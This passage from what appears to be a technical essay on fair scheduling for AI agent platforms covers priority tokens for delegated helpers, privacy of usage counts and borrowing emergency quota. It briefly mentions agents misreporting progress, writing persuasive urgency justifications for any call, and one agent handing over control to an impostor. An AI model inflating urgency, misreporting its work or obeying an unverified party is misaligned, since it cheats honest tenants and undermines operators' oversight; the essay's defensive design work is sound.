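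A platform can also accept unverified claims and limit what an agent can gain from false ones. Liu and colleagues treat a tool's progress reports as untrusted and use a system of credits to limit how much a session can benefit from misreporting.

Measurement reduces privacy because the platform has to keep records of what each customer does. The platform can limit this by storing counts instead of text and deleting them after the bill is settled. The progress reports that Liu and colleagues use contain only times, counts, totals and stages of work, and are sent separately from the tool's output. Even counts can reveal something, since a competitor who saw that a company's software had doubled from 66 files to 132 would learn that a large project was under way.

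### Rule 7: Carry priority along delegated work, up to the original grant

If an urgent job has to wait for a helper, the helper's calls should have the urgent job's priority. Otherwise ordinary work can hold up the urgent job, as it did on Mars Pathfinder before engineers turned on priority inheritance. But together, the helpers should never receive more than the platform granted to the original principal.

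Suppose the tenant uses one of its 100 hourly claims to investigate an outage. Its orchestrator starts five helpers, and each makes ten calls to the model. If all 50 calls inherit high priority from that one claim, the tenant can turn 100 claims into 5,000 high-priority calls. If each call uses its own claim, two such investigations use up the hour's allowance. A better rule would let each claim cover a fixed amount of work, for example 20,000 tokens, which the orchestrator and its helpers share. After that, their calls get ordinary priority unless the orchestrator uses another claim. The tenant then gets at most 2 million high-priority tokens an hour, whether it splits the work across many calls or packs several jobs into one.

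The fair share in Duru follows a similar rule. With four processors and eight active jobs, each job is entitled to half a processor, whether it runs one agent or five. A job that starts more agents splits the same share among them.

To apply the limit, the gateway could issue a signed token for each urgent job, stating the job's highest priority, its remaining budget and when the token expires. Helpers would attach the token to their calls and could pass on a lower priority but not a higher one. The token would expire when the job ends, so that a helper left running does not keep its high priority. The gateway has to keep the running total of spending itself, because several helpers may draw on the same budget at once.

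If Ann's urgent job is waiting for a lock held by Ben's slow job, speeding up Ben's job should count against Ann's budget, since she benefits. The platform itself should track the lock.

Delegation can also expose a customer's identity to agents that don't need it. The token that Lotfi and colleagues propose for A2A would reveal the customer to the last agent in a chain, even if that agent only converts currencies. A priority token could instead carry a job number that only the gateway can connect to the tenant. This works within one platform, but if the task passes to another company, that company's gateway cannot look up the number. The second company has to trust the first gateway's signature, or give the first company an allowance to divide as it chooses.

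### Emergencies that exceed the allowance

A quota on urgent calls fails honest tenants when they have more emergencies than the quota allows. If a tenant has a quota of 100 urgent calls per hour and 130 calls are urgent, the gateway downgrades 30 of them. Asking agents to explain why their calls are urgent would not help much, since an agent can write a convincing explanation for any call.

The gateway could let tenants borrow claims from later hours at a penalty. It might grant 30 extra claims now and deduct 60 from the next hour's 100, leaving 40. A tenant with a real emergency would accept this, but one that exaggerated every hour would soon have no claims left. Borrowing still needs a limit, which an all-day outage would exhaust.

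Beyond that limit, a named person at the tenant could approve more claims, and the operator could review the approvals afterwards. The gateway should verify that person's identity through their account, not through a message that an agent has read, because one agent has already handed over control after trusting an impostor's display name. Waiting for approval causes delays, especially at night. An organisation whose work cannot wait, such as an ambulance service, should not depend on a shared allowance. Lee and colleagues' survey lists providers that sell reserved capacity, which costs money even when idle.

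No allowance works when every tenant has an emergency at once, for example when a failure at a large cloud provider sends all their agents looking for the cause. All the urgent labels may then be true, but they no longer help the gateway decide which call to serve first. The operator needs spare capacity or an order of precedence agreed with its tenants beforehand.
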